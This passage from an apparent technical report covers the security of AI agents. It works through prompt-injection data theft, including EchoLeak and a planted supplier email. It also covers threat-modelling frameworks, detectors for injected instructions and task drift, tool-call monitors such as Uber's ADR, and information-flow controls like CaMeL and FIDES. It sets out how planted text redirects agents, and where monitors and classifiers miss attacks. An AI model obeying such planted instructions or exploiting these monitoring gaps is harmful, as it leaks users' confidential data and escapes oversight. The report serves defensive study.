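| Behaviour analytics | Normal activity is stable | Activity changes with every request | Bulk exports, repeated attempts to sign in |
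| Logs | The record shows who caused an action | The record shows the account, not the text that prompted the action | Which data an account opened, and when |

### A data-flow diagram of the theft

Threat modelling is the practice of looking for such weaknesses before an attacker does, usually on a drawing of the system. In a data-flow diagram, analysts draw the people, programs and data stores, with arrows for the data that moves between them. They then draw trust boundaries, which separate parts under different control, and examine every arrow that crosses one. For the purchasing manager's agent, the arrows are:

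- Outsider → mail server → mailbox: an email arrives.
- Manager → agent software: a request to summarise the week's emails.
- Mailbox → agent software: the emails, including the outsider's.
- Shared drive → agent software: a supplier contract.
- Agent software → model: one prompt containing all of this text.
- Model → agent software: a tool call.
- Agent software → mail server → outside address: a message containing the contract.

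If an analyst draws a boundary around the company on a diagram of the system, only the arrows for the arriving email and the departing message cross it. All the other arrows connect parts that the company trusts. The email arrives at a mail server that is meant to accept messages from strangers, and the departing message comes from an account that writes to outside suppliers every day.

The important crossing happens inside the model, where the outsider's text affects what the agent does with the contract. The diagram can't show this crossing because it draws boundaries only between components and treats the model as a single process.

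With ordinary software, an analyst could open up the process and trace which inputs affect which outputs. If a program files an email in one routine and prints a contract in another, the email cannot affect the printing unless some code connects them. In a language model, any text in the context window may influence any later output. The cautious assumption is therefore:

trust(output) = the lowest trust of any input

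secrecy(output) = the highest secrecy of any input

In the manager's case, the tool call deserves no more trust than the outsider's email, but it needs the same secrecy as the contract because it may carry the company's most confidential text. The levels of trust and secrecy also change during a session. The same tool call would have deserved the manager's level of trust before the agent opened the email, but most diagrams give each component one fixed level.

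An analyst can fix the diagram by placing the model outside the company's boundary once it has read outside text. Each tool call then crosses the boundary, and the analyst must ask what checks it. This resembles the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. For an agent that works with mail, this placement makes nearly every tool call suspect. The diagram can therefore show the problem, but only if the analyst already knows that reading an email can redirect the model.

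### STRIDE and the intrusion kill chain

STRIDE is a checklist that Microsoft engineers created in 1999 for use with such diagrams. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In the contract theft, the outsider can write under their own name, so the attack doesn't require spoofing. Nobody alters the stored contract or breaks into an account. Information disclosure applies, but that category describes the result and not the cause.

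STRIDE's six categories can cover this attack. The outsider tampers with the model's instructions and in effect gains the manager's privileges, and Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as a form of privilege escalation. But the categories do not lead an analyst to the attack, because someone checking one component at a time will find a mailbox, a drive and a mail server that all enforce their permissions correctly. The checklist becomes useful again once the analyst treats the model as something outsiders can influence. Under repudiation, for example, the analyst would ask whether an attack can hide its source, as the EchoLeak email did by suppressing Copilot's citation.

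Researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin published the intrusion kill chain in 2011. It divides an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious file or message), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The model appeals to defenders because breaking any one stage stops the attack, so a long intrusion gives them many chances to stop it.

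EchoLeak gave a company few chances to stop the attack. The attacker installed nothing and needed no channel to a compromised machine. After delivery, the rest of the attack happened while Copilot wrote an answer and the browser displayed it. Reddy and Gujral still present EchoLeak as a kill chain that could have been stopped at Microsoft's classifier, its link filter or the browser policy. The kill chain model can fit this attack if its stages are changed, but Microsoft, not its customers, controlled all three of those defenses.

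Some other attacks fit the kill chain's original stages better. A poisoned memory works much like installed malware, since it persists after the first contact. In Reprompt, the attacker's server kept returning new instructions, which is effectively command and control. But no stage of the kill chain covers the courier's email, which had no attacker. STRIDE can label that leak as information disclosure, but analysts who think mainly about what an attacker might do are unlikely to look for it.

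### What the newer frameworks add

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 on 9 December 2025. Its resource page still listed that edition in December 2026 (OWASP, 2025). The ten risks include agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, memory and context poisoning, and insecure communication between agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of the entries to known incidents, with EchoLeak as the example of goal hijack.

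OWASP's AI agent risk list has a name for a stranger's text that changes what an agent is trying to do, and STRIDE does not. The list also covers some accidents, since tool misuse can result from ambiguous prompts or excessive privileges as well as from poisoned input, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. OWASP also adds the principle of "least agency", which Aikido summarises as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This principle limits what an agent may decide by itself, whereas least privilege limits what it can reach. Least agency would rule out the unrequested renewal in OpenAI's example of an invoice agent.

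OWASP sorts risks mostly by cause, so data theft is spread across several entries instead of having its own. The sorting is also debatable. Sotiropoulos and colleagues file the GitHub attack under supply chain vulnerabilities, but GitHub's connector was genuine and worked as designed, so a company that vetted its connectors more carefully would still have approved it.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues attacks in more detail. Its ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques is a standard reference for security teams, and ATLAS is the counterpart for attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in version 5.0.0, which introduced entries for poisoning an agent's memory and changing its configuration. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45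 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project phase that ended in April 2026. Some of these may already be in version 5.0.0, so the numbers cannot be added together. MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, so a company that relies on it should record which release it used.

The ATLAS technique *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes the leaks through tool calls almost exactly. MITRE D3FEND defines it as using an agent's tools to send data to an attacker inside the tool's inputs, as part of an action that looks legitimate, such as sending an email, editing a document or updating a customer record. The definition covers legitimate tools, so it fits the GitHub attack better than OWASP's supply chain entry does. D3FEND is MITRE's catalogue of defences, which it links to attacks through the files, network traffic and other digital objects that both involve. It lists no such objects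 for this technique yet, so a security team can look up the attack by name but will not find the matching defences there.

ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means that it worked in research, "demonstrated" that it worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker used it in a real incident. By these definitions, EchoLeak alone would make its method "demonstrated", while the malicious postmark-mcp connector, a real incident, would make its method "realized". This difference matters to a company with a limited budget, and a plain top-ten list does not show it.

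The main ATT&CK catalogue has also added techniques that target or use AI. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, adds them to the part covering company networks, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). These additions may reach more defenders than ATLAS does, because many companies already organise their detection rules around ATT&CK.

The MAESTRO framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, is a method for analysing threats rather than a catalogue of them. Ken Huang introduced it in February 2025 in response to gaps in STRIDE and similar methods. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. Analysts look for threats within each layer and then for threats that span several. The search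 across layers is the useful part here, because the contract theft starts in the data, passes through the model and ends in a tool. MAESTRO makes analysts more likely to notice such a path, but they can still fill in all seven layers and treat the model as one trusted component.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), and in February Booth and colleagues published their concept paper on agent identity. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, summarizes the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and continues to accept feedback there. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence",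 the name that a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use for AI.) NCCoE plans to publish a practice guide with worked examples but has not yet done so.

In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues rightly ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. They propose tracking the origin of prompts and input data so that software can assess the risk of an action. But they exclude retrieval-augmented generation, the general term for lookups like the Copilot grounding step that EchoLeak depended on. An assistant that only retrieves information and answers questions could therefore fall outside the project.

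### Old advice and missing ideas

Many security engineers would object, with good evidence, that little of this is new. Reddy and Gujral match every step of EchoLeak to controls in SP 800-53, NIST's general security and privacy catalogue, whose current revision dates from 2020. The table follows their mapping, and its last column adds a judgement about why each control was not enough.

| Step in EchoLeak | Existing SP 800-53 controls | What stood in the way |
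|---|---|---|
| An outside email carries hidden instructions | Input validation, spam protection, system monitoring | No reliable way to validate ordinary prose |
| Copilot retrieves the email for an internal question | Least privilege | A known principle that costs usefulness |
| The answer contains an outside link | Information flow enforcement, boundary protection, system monitoring | A filter that recognised only some links |
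| The answer contains a picture that loads by itself | The same three | Little, since the browser policy blocked unknown sites |
| A Teams service fetches the attacker's address | The same three, plus limits on access points | A known kind of server fault |
| The answer hides its source | Content, generation and review of audit records | Software can record what it retrieved, but not which text caused the answer |

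The zero-click leak sent data out by a route already familiar to web developers. Reddy and Gujral rate address allowlists, a strict browser policy, a controlled proxy for images, and human approval as measures that would stop it, and none of these is specific to language models. They do not include separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt. Their ratings are theoretical because they ran no experiments, but Lan and colleagues' comparison of an allowlist with tags on web content is consistent with them.

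Least privilege would also have stopped EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral write that the attack would fail by design if Copilot never used email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. That rule requires no new theory, but companies would have to accept that Copilot would overlook a new customer's message.

NIST staff make the same case about identity, writing that many of the problems "are not new" and have troubled identity management for decades. They list shared passwords, long-lived access tokens, overly broad permissions and too much reliance on human approval. Several of the incidents involved these problems. The Drift intruder used stolen tokens that worked for anyone who held them. The standards NIST recommends include short-lived tokens and tokens that work only for a holder who can prove possession of a matching key. Either might have limited the damage, though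 an intruder inside Drift's own systems might also have taken the keys. The coding assistant that read every environment variable found live passwords because someone had left them there. Clicking "Always Allow" also has a precedent in MFA fatigue, in which attackers send so many sign-in prompts that the victim finally approves one.

The mapping to SP 800-53 is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because Reddy and Gujral drew it up after the attack and the catalogue is so broad that almost any incident fits under some heading. Finding a heading for an attack also doesn't provide a method for stopping it. "Input validation" works when an engineer can specify valid input, such as the format of a date or an account number. Nobody can do this for a supplier's email, because the harmless and harmful versions may both politely ask for a document. "Information flow enforcement" is the right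 goal, but software that enforces it has to know which inputs an output depends on, and inside a context window the cautious assumption is that it depends on all of them.

NIST's plans suggest that it considers the current catalogue insufficient. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to adapt the controls to particular kinds of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. The project page has an annotated outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications, but no draft for agents yet. The NIST post that describes many identity problems as old also states that agents create new ones.

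Other evidence supports a middle position. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among commenters that agents bring novel threats and that established principles remain relevant but need adapting. People who respond to a request about agent security may be more inclined than others to see the threats as novel, so their agreement that established principles still apply is the stronger evidence. Cunningham and Dotter likewise call traditional security models essential but incomplete.

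One way to tell whether a leak resulted from neglected practice is to ask whether an engineer could have written the rule to prevent it before language models existed, in a form that software could check. Such rules include "this token expires in an hour", "this agent may read only the public repository" and "this server must not fetch URLs for strangers". By this test, Drift, GitLost, the passwords in environment variables and most of the ways data could leave Copilot resulted from neglected practice. PixelLeak mostly did too, because companies could have barred agents from posting to personal or public repositories.

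Three other rules fail the test:

- Act on an email only where the user would want its requests followed.
- Refuse a tool call if a stranger's text caused it.
- Send a permitted recipient only what the task needs.

Managers have long expected all of this from employees, but there is still no way to state these expectations precisely enough for software to enforce. For the last rule, Tran-Truong and colleagues' proof means that the software would also have to read each message's content.

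Failure to follow known security practices therefore explains most of the published routes by which data left, while gaps in the security models themselves explain why a stranger's email could direct the agent at all. The sceptics are right that companies should use expiring tokens, narrow permissions and limits on outgoing traffic this year, because these measures are available now and reduce the damage even from causes nobody has yet discovered. But they won't fully protect an agent that has to read suppliers' mail and reply with prices, because it must still accept untrusted input and send information out. NIST's staff will have to decide what input validation means for an ordinary-looking email when they write their overlay for single agents.

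## Detecting malicious instructions and unusual agent behaviour

A company can train software on examples of harmful emails and ordinary requests, since nobody can write a rule that separates the two. The resulting detector scores each item and raises an alert when the score passes a chosen threshold. Detectors for agents fall into three types, depending on what they examine.

| Family | What it examines | What it computes | What it reports | Main blind spot |
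|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifiers | An incoming email, web page or tool result | Resemblance to known injections | A score for the text | Planted requests that read like ordinary work |
| Task-drift detectors | The model's internal activity or written reasoning | Whether the model is still on the user's task | A score at each step | Decisions the model makes after the check |
| Tool-call monitors | The agent's calls, usually with their contents | Distance from expected behaviour | A score for a call or a whole session | Thefts made up of a few normal calls |

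Leaks with no attacker, such as the email that gave a courier a customer's card number, are hard for all of them.

### When almost every document is harmless

Studies of detectors use these measures:

- The true-positive rate (TPR), or detection rate, is the share of malicious items that trigger an alert.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that trigger an alert.
- Precision is the share of alerts that concern a malicious item.

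Precision depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector. If π is the share of items that are malicious, then

precision = (TPR × π) ÷ (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

Suppose a company's agents read 200,000 documents a day, two of which are malicious, and its detector catches 95% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it catches 1.9 malicious documents and wrongly flags about 2,000 harmless ones, so about one alert in 1,050 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to review, the company needs 21 full-time reviewers, each of whom would see a real attack about once every eleven working days.

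A higher detection rate hardly helps. Even if the detector caught both malicious documents every day, only one alert in 1,000 would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. Few tests are large enough to establish such a rate. Even with no false alarms, a test would need about 300,000 harmless documents to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000.

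A detector that is usually right where attacks are fairly common can therefore raise mostly false alarms where they are rare. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched nearly 200,000 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ for hidden text meant to sway automated screening, and found it in about 1% of them. One of the paper's detectors compares what a person would see on the page with the text that software extracts from the file. Of the CVs it flagged, 93% did contain such text, and it wrongly flagged about 44 of some 61,000 harmless ones. If it checked 200,000 documents a day and only two were malicious, the same error rate would produce about 144 false alarms a day, and at best one alert in 73 would be real.

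### Classifiers that read incoming content

A content classifier is usually a small language model that reads each tool result before the agent does and estimates the probability that it contains an injection. Other software then drops the text, stops the task or requests further review. This defence is easy to add because the agent needs no changes. Microsoft's classifier, which the EchoLeak email bypassed, is one example.

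*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 such classifiers. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, without running a model. This produced tool results that were certain to be harmless, and Liu then planted instructions in them to create attacks. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code. The detection rates below use a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on each benchmark, and the last two columns use each classifier's default threshold.

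| Classifier | BIPIA attacks caught | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
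| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A company that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would get a classifier that misses nearly every AgentDojo attack. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. They also trained it on most of the attack texts that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those attacks no more often than attacks that weren't in its training data. Detection seems to depend on whether the training examples look like the tool results an agent reads. Horizon-Labs's training data included such examples, and Liu found no attack text in it that also appeared in the benchmarks.

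PIGuard also gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. One false alarm can stop a whole task, so flagging 30% of the results would have stopped 60% of the tasks. Horizon-Labs did far better. It flagged none of the 339 harmless results on AgentDojo, but a sample that small is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 0.9%. On τ-bench it flagged 0.7% of results, a rate that would produce 1,400 false alarms a day if it checked 200,000 documents daily.

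These classifiers are fast. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, Meta's Prompt Guard took 0.03 seconds per CV, so one copy could scan 200,000 similar documents in under two hours. It flagged only 5 of 100 CVs that contained hidden text, but more than 90% of the hidden text in their data consisted of keywords, such as extra skills, not instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence about data theft, which requires the agent to act.

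A company can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge each text, but the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares four wordings on about 10,000 texts. One caught 11% of indirect injections with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, and another caught 93% with a false-alarm rate of 18.9%. A vendor's advertised detection rate for an AI judge is therefore incomplete without the false-alarm rate.

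### Signs that the model has left the user's task

A task-drift detector measures how the model reacts to a text. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early one, Microsoft's TaskTracker. The paper defines task drift as any departure from the user's request caused by outside text, even if the departure is harmless.

As a model reads, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. TaskTracker records the activations after the model has read only the user's request, and again after it has also read the outside document. It then calculates

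change = activations(request + document) − activations(request).

TaskTracker uses a simple classifier to decide whether the change looks like the effect of a new instruction. The researchers built a set of more than 500,000 examples and tested six models. TaskTracker achieved an AUROC of at least 0.99, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On about 13,000 harder examples from a private collection, the AUROC was 0.934, and it rose to 0.989 after retraining on similar material. AUROC does not measure how many false alarms a detector raises at a given threshold, so even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 may be unusable when attacks are rare.

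A later paper, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026), found a problem with such scores. It studied probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, using about 23,000 AgentDojo runs collected for each of six open models. In the usual test, the harmless examples come from other moments in the attacked runs, so they also differ from the attacks in position and length. A baseline that used only seven measures of position and length scored between 0.91 and 0.98.

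The researchers then compared each attack with the same moment in the same task without an injection. Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless moments at the default threshold. Kale and Vishwanath added such moments and harmless notices formatted like attacks to the training data, and changed the type of classifier. False alarms on the harmless moments fell to 17%.

With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal tool results, the improved probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had misled the agent. It caught 82% in applications that were not in its training data. The rates in the 200,000-document example are therefore realistic for a good detector in conditions like those it was trained on. Ordinary office mail may be harder, because at the default threshold the improved probe still flagged a third of harmless instructions to people, such as a reminder to bring a laptop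 to a workshop.

Running a probe takes little computation, because the model already produces the activations. Most of the extra computation comes from checking the probe's alerts. At the default threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million tool results to a second check, and the improved one would send 74,000. Assuming one second per check, that is about 88 hours of computing for the standard probe and 21 for the improved one.

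A company that rents a model has to rely on the provider to run a probe, and Kale and Vishwanath note that Anthropic runs such probes across many of its products. When the text arrives, a probe can detect that the agent has read an injection, but it cannot fully predict what the agent will do. Agents built on reasoning models write hundreds of tokens between reading an injection and acting, and *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) finds that they make part of the decision to obey during that time. A monitor that reads this reasoning can wait for the plan and compare it with the user's request.

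### Sequences of tool calls

Tool-call monitors apply the idea behind user-behaviour analytics to an agent's session. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls. A company can record these at a network gateway without seeing the agent's prompts or reasoning, so the method suits rented models.

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested several versions of an attack detector on a benchmark with 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. A small language model converted each tool call's arguments and results into numbers that represent their meaning, and a classifier then judged whether the session had been attacked. One of the best classifiers caught 92.7% of attacked sessions with 7.1% false alarms. On a second benchmark, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, it caught 64.3% with 27.4% false alarms. Even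 at the lower false-alarm rate, 10,000 harmless sessions a day would produce about 700 false alerts.

Monitors detected attacks much better when they could see the contents of the tool calls. A monitor given only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, scored an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.92 for the same type of monitor with the contents. Metadata can miss an attack because an agent that opens a file and sends an email produces the same sequence of calls whether the recipient is a colleague or a thief. Attacks that changed only the inputs to a tool were also the hardest to detect, and in one test run the monitor caught 37% of them.

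Zavrak also found that including the same tasks in the training and test data inflated the metadata monitor's score from 0.64 to 0.90, because the monitor had learned to recognise the tasks. In the main benchmark, all the attacks targeted one model, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so the classifier may have partly learned that model's style rather than signs of an attack.

The method uses no large language model at detection time, so it should need little computing power. But it scores a session only after the session has ended, when any stolen data has already left. Monitors that work during a session need to see enough calls before they can judge it. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes AgentDojo's runs of three to five calls as too short for this, and joins 20 to 30 tasks into one session for its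 tests. Its behaviour detector starts scoring at the twentieth event, but an agent can read an email, open a contract and send it away in three calls. This is a good reason for the other half of the design, which checks each call against a map of what the user's task requires.

A monitor can also stop working when the agent's underlying model changes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor for malfunctions whose measurements take less than a millisecond per step. When it was calibrated on one small model and moved to another, it did no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the new model, its AUROC was 0.885. The paper covers malfunctions, not attacks, but monitors for attacks probably have the same problem. A company that switches models every few months would have to recalibrate its monitor each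 time.

### Alerts from real agents at Uber

Published tests on real company agents are rare, and Zavrak leaves real attack logs to future work. The main exception is the system described in *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which had been in use at Uber for more than ten months. It covers over 7,200 computers and more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. ADR combines task-drift detection with tool-call monitoring by examining the user's prompts, the agent's written reasoning and its tool calls. One language model quickly clears obviously harmless sessions. A second model investigates the rest and can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and company policy.

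On the researchers' own benchmark, ADR caught 28 of 42 attacks and flagged none of 260 harmless tasks. It took an average of 18.5 seconds and cost $0.024 per task, so 10,000 similar sessions a day would cost about $240. On AgentDojo, it caught all 38 attacks but flagged 3 of 55 harmless tasks.

At Uber, analysts judged 49% of ADR's alerts to be false, 17% to be correct but harmless, and 34% to be real problems. Uber's own security testers caused most of the harmless alerts. The false alerts are consistent with ADR's perfect benchmark result, because zero false alarms in 260 tasks is compatible with a rate of about 1%, or 100 a day at Uber's volume. Li and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to complex sessions, such as those analysing large collections of code.

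A precision of 34% is far better than one in 1,050, but ADR mostly found problems much more common than planted instructions, most often passwords, access keys and other credentials that had inadvertently left the company's network. So its precision for prompt injection alone could be much lower. The figures from Uber also don't show how many attacks ADR missed.

### What a second check changes

Suppose the company with 200,000 documents sends every alert to a second detector that also has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If the two detectors make independent mistakes, the false alarms fall from 2,000 a day to 20. The last column shows the results if the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms.

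| | One check | Two independent checks | Two checks that share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alerts per day | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| False alerts per day | 2,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 550 |
| Malicious documents missed | 5% | 10% | 10% |

With independent checks, one person could review all the alerts in under two hours. ADR's slower investigation costs $0.029 per item, so checking 2,000 alerts would cost a reasonable $58 a day, compared with $5,800 for all 200,000 documents.

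The difficult part of combining detectors is making their errors independent. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably both miss an attack phrased as a polite request and both flag the same harmless reminder. It makes more sense to combine checks that examine different things, such as the incoming text and the agent's outgoing request.

The CV study gives figures for such a combination. One detector started from font sizes and colours, while the other compared images of the pages with the extracted text. Both flagged the same 517 CVs as suspicious, and all 100 of these that Zhang and colleagues reviewed by hand were real cases. Of the CVs that only one detector flagged, about half to three fifths were real cases. Requiring both detectors to agree would therefore have removed nearly all the false alarms, but also about 29% of the real cases that the two found between them.

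ADR has a similar trade-off. When Li and colleagues removed the quick first pass and investigated every benchmark task in full, detection rose from 67% to about 80%, with two false alarms. The slower model caught attacks that the first pass had marked as safe.

### The case for imperfect detectors

Liu calls the measured detection rates upper bounds, because detectors that score well on fixed tests have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. A company that relied on a detector to protect its contracts would be taking a large risk.

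Supporters of detection can argue that it is useful even if it doesn't stop every attack. A filter that blocks crude injections makes attackers spend time on better ones, and each failed attempt may alert the company that someone is trying. The CV data may show some deterrence. In one of the two collections, the share of CVs with hidden text fell from about 1.2% in 2024 to 0.67% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned of the practice, but they found no direct evidence of the cause.

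The case for using detectors in investigations is stronger. Suppose a contract leaks, and the company's records show that the agent read 400 messages in the session in which it opened the contract. A detector with the rates in the example would have flagged about four harmless messages and, with 95% probability, the malicious one. An investigator could read all five in a few minutes. Alerts that are nearly useless as daily warnings become useful once other evidence has narrowed the search, so it can be worth saving every score even if nobody reviews most of them.

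A company can also use detection to decide which preventive rule to write. ADR collected records only once an hour, so credentials had often left the network before an alert appeared. There were also too many alerts to review by hand. Uber replaced the exposed credentials and added a simple filter that blocks prompts containing credentials before they reach the model. The filter works without a language model, and 206 of the 212 credentials it flagged were real.

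## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

Uber's filter works because passwords and access keys have a recognisable form. The price a company pays one supplier is only a number, and nothing in the number shows that a competing supplier must not see it. Information-flow control protects such data without having to recognise it. Software outside the model records where each item came from and who may receive it, and uses those records to allow or block tool calls. This is also commonly called taint tracking, because untrusted or secret data "taints" whatever the agent makes from it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to Dorothy Denning's work in 1976.

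### Two labels and a check

Every item gets a provenance label with two parts. One says whether its source is trusted, and the other lists the people who may receive it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how labels pass from inputs to results. If the agent makes an item y from inputs x₁ to xₙ, then

trust(y) = trusted if every input is trusted, and untrusted otherwise

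readers(y) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

The symbol ∩ keeps only the people who appear on every list. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. A language model's inputs are everything in its context window.

Before a tool call that sends data out, the software applies both labels:

allow the call if trust(call) = trusted and recipients ⊆ readers(data)

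A call is allowed only if no untrusted text influenced it and every recipient is on the data's list of readers. The trust check stops a stranger's email from triggering an action. The readers check limits where data can go, whatever prompted the call, so it also covers leaks with no attacker.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of such a leak. Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but is not yet allowed to see them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex is allowed to read its output, so the software stops it from replying to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could have replied to him.

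### A reply to a supplier

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to answer a supplier who wants to know when to deliver. The supplier's email also contains a hidden instruction to include its competitors' prices in the reply. The agent reads the email, opens the internal price list and writes a reply.

| Item | Trust | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's request | Trusted | Anyone |
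| Supplier's email | Untrusted | Manager, supplier |
| Context window after the email | Untrusted | Manager, supplier |
| Internal price list | Trusted | Purchasing team, including the manager |
| Context window after the price list | Untrusted | Manager |
| Reply | Untrusted | Manager |

The reply fails both checks because untrusted text was in the context window when the model wrote it, and the supplier is not a permitted reader. The software blocks the call without examining the wording, so disguising the instruction does not help the attacker.

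Now suppose the email is harmless and the agent opened the price list just to look up a product code. The agent replies "please deliver in the second week of January" and includes no prices. The labels are the same as before, so the software blocks this reply too.

A less strict sample rule from Microsoft, written for chat messages, lets the software send a message if the context is trusted or if every recipient is already allowed to read the content. Otherwise, the software asks the user. Under that rule, the agent could answer the supplier freely until it opened the price list, after which it would need the manager's approval even to send a date.

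### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, reduces the number of blocked calls by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. It builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the emails and documents but cannot call tools. Its answers go into variables whose contents the privileged model never sees, so an instruction in an email cannot add a step to the program.

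An email can still corrupt a value that the program uses. If one step looks up Bob's address in a message, the quarantined model might return the attacker's address. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the CaMeL software that runs the program tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these tags at every tool call. An address taken from an email counts as untrusted, so a company's policy can require approval before the agent sends a message to it.

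*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark while completing a comparable number of tasks. Three later papers tested CaMeL again. *SecureClaw* (2026) used the whole benchmark, and *Agent-Sentry* (2026) used a wider set that added more open-ended tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, used only AgentDojo's banking tasks but compared CaMeL with its data policies on and off.

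| Rerun of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all of AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| *Agent-Sentry*, wider set | 0.7% | 31% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | 0 of 588 | 36 of 96 runs (38%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | 5 of 622 | 66 of 96 runs (69%) |

CaMeL stopped attacks in the reruns, but the results don't support the claim about comparable performance. All three papers propose competing designs, so CaMeL's own developers might have configured it better. Garby and colleagues' comparison is the most informative because the same people ran the same system with and without the policies. The policies cut the number of completed tasks almost in half, and the two models tested, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, each completed 18 of 48 runs. A more capable model probably won't complete many of the lost tasks,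 because the policies permit no successful plan for some of them.

Separating planning from reading provided most of the protection. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Such attacks generally fail even without a label check. The labels matter for the other 47, where the agent has a legitimate reason to use the tool that the attacker wants.

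### FIDES: labels inside the loop

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents.

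In the supplier example, the email and the price list could both stay in variables. The agent could look up a product code in the price list and still send a delivery date, because the date would not inherit the price list's label. A reply containing prices would inherit the label, so the software would block it.

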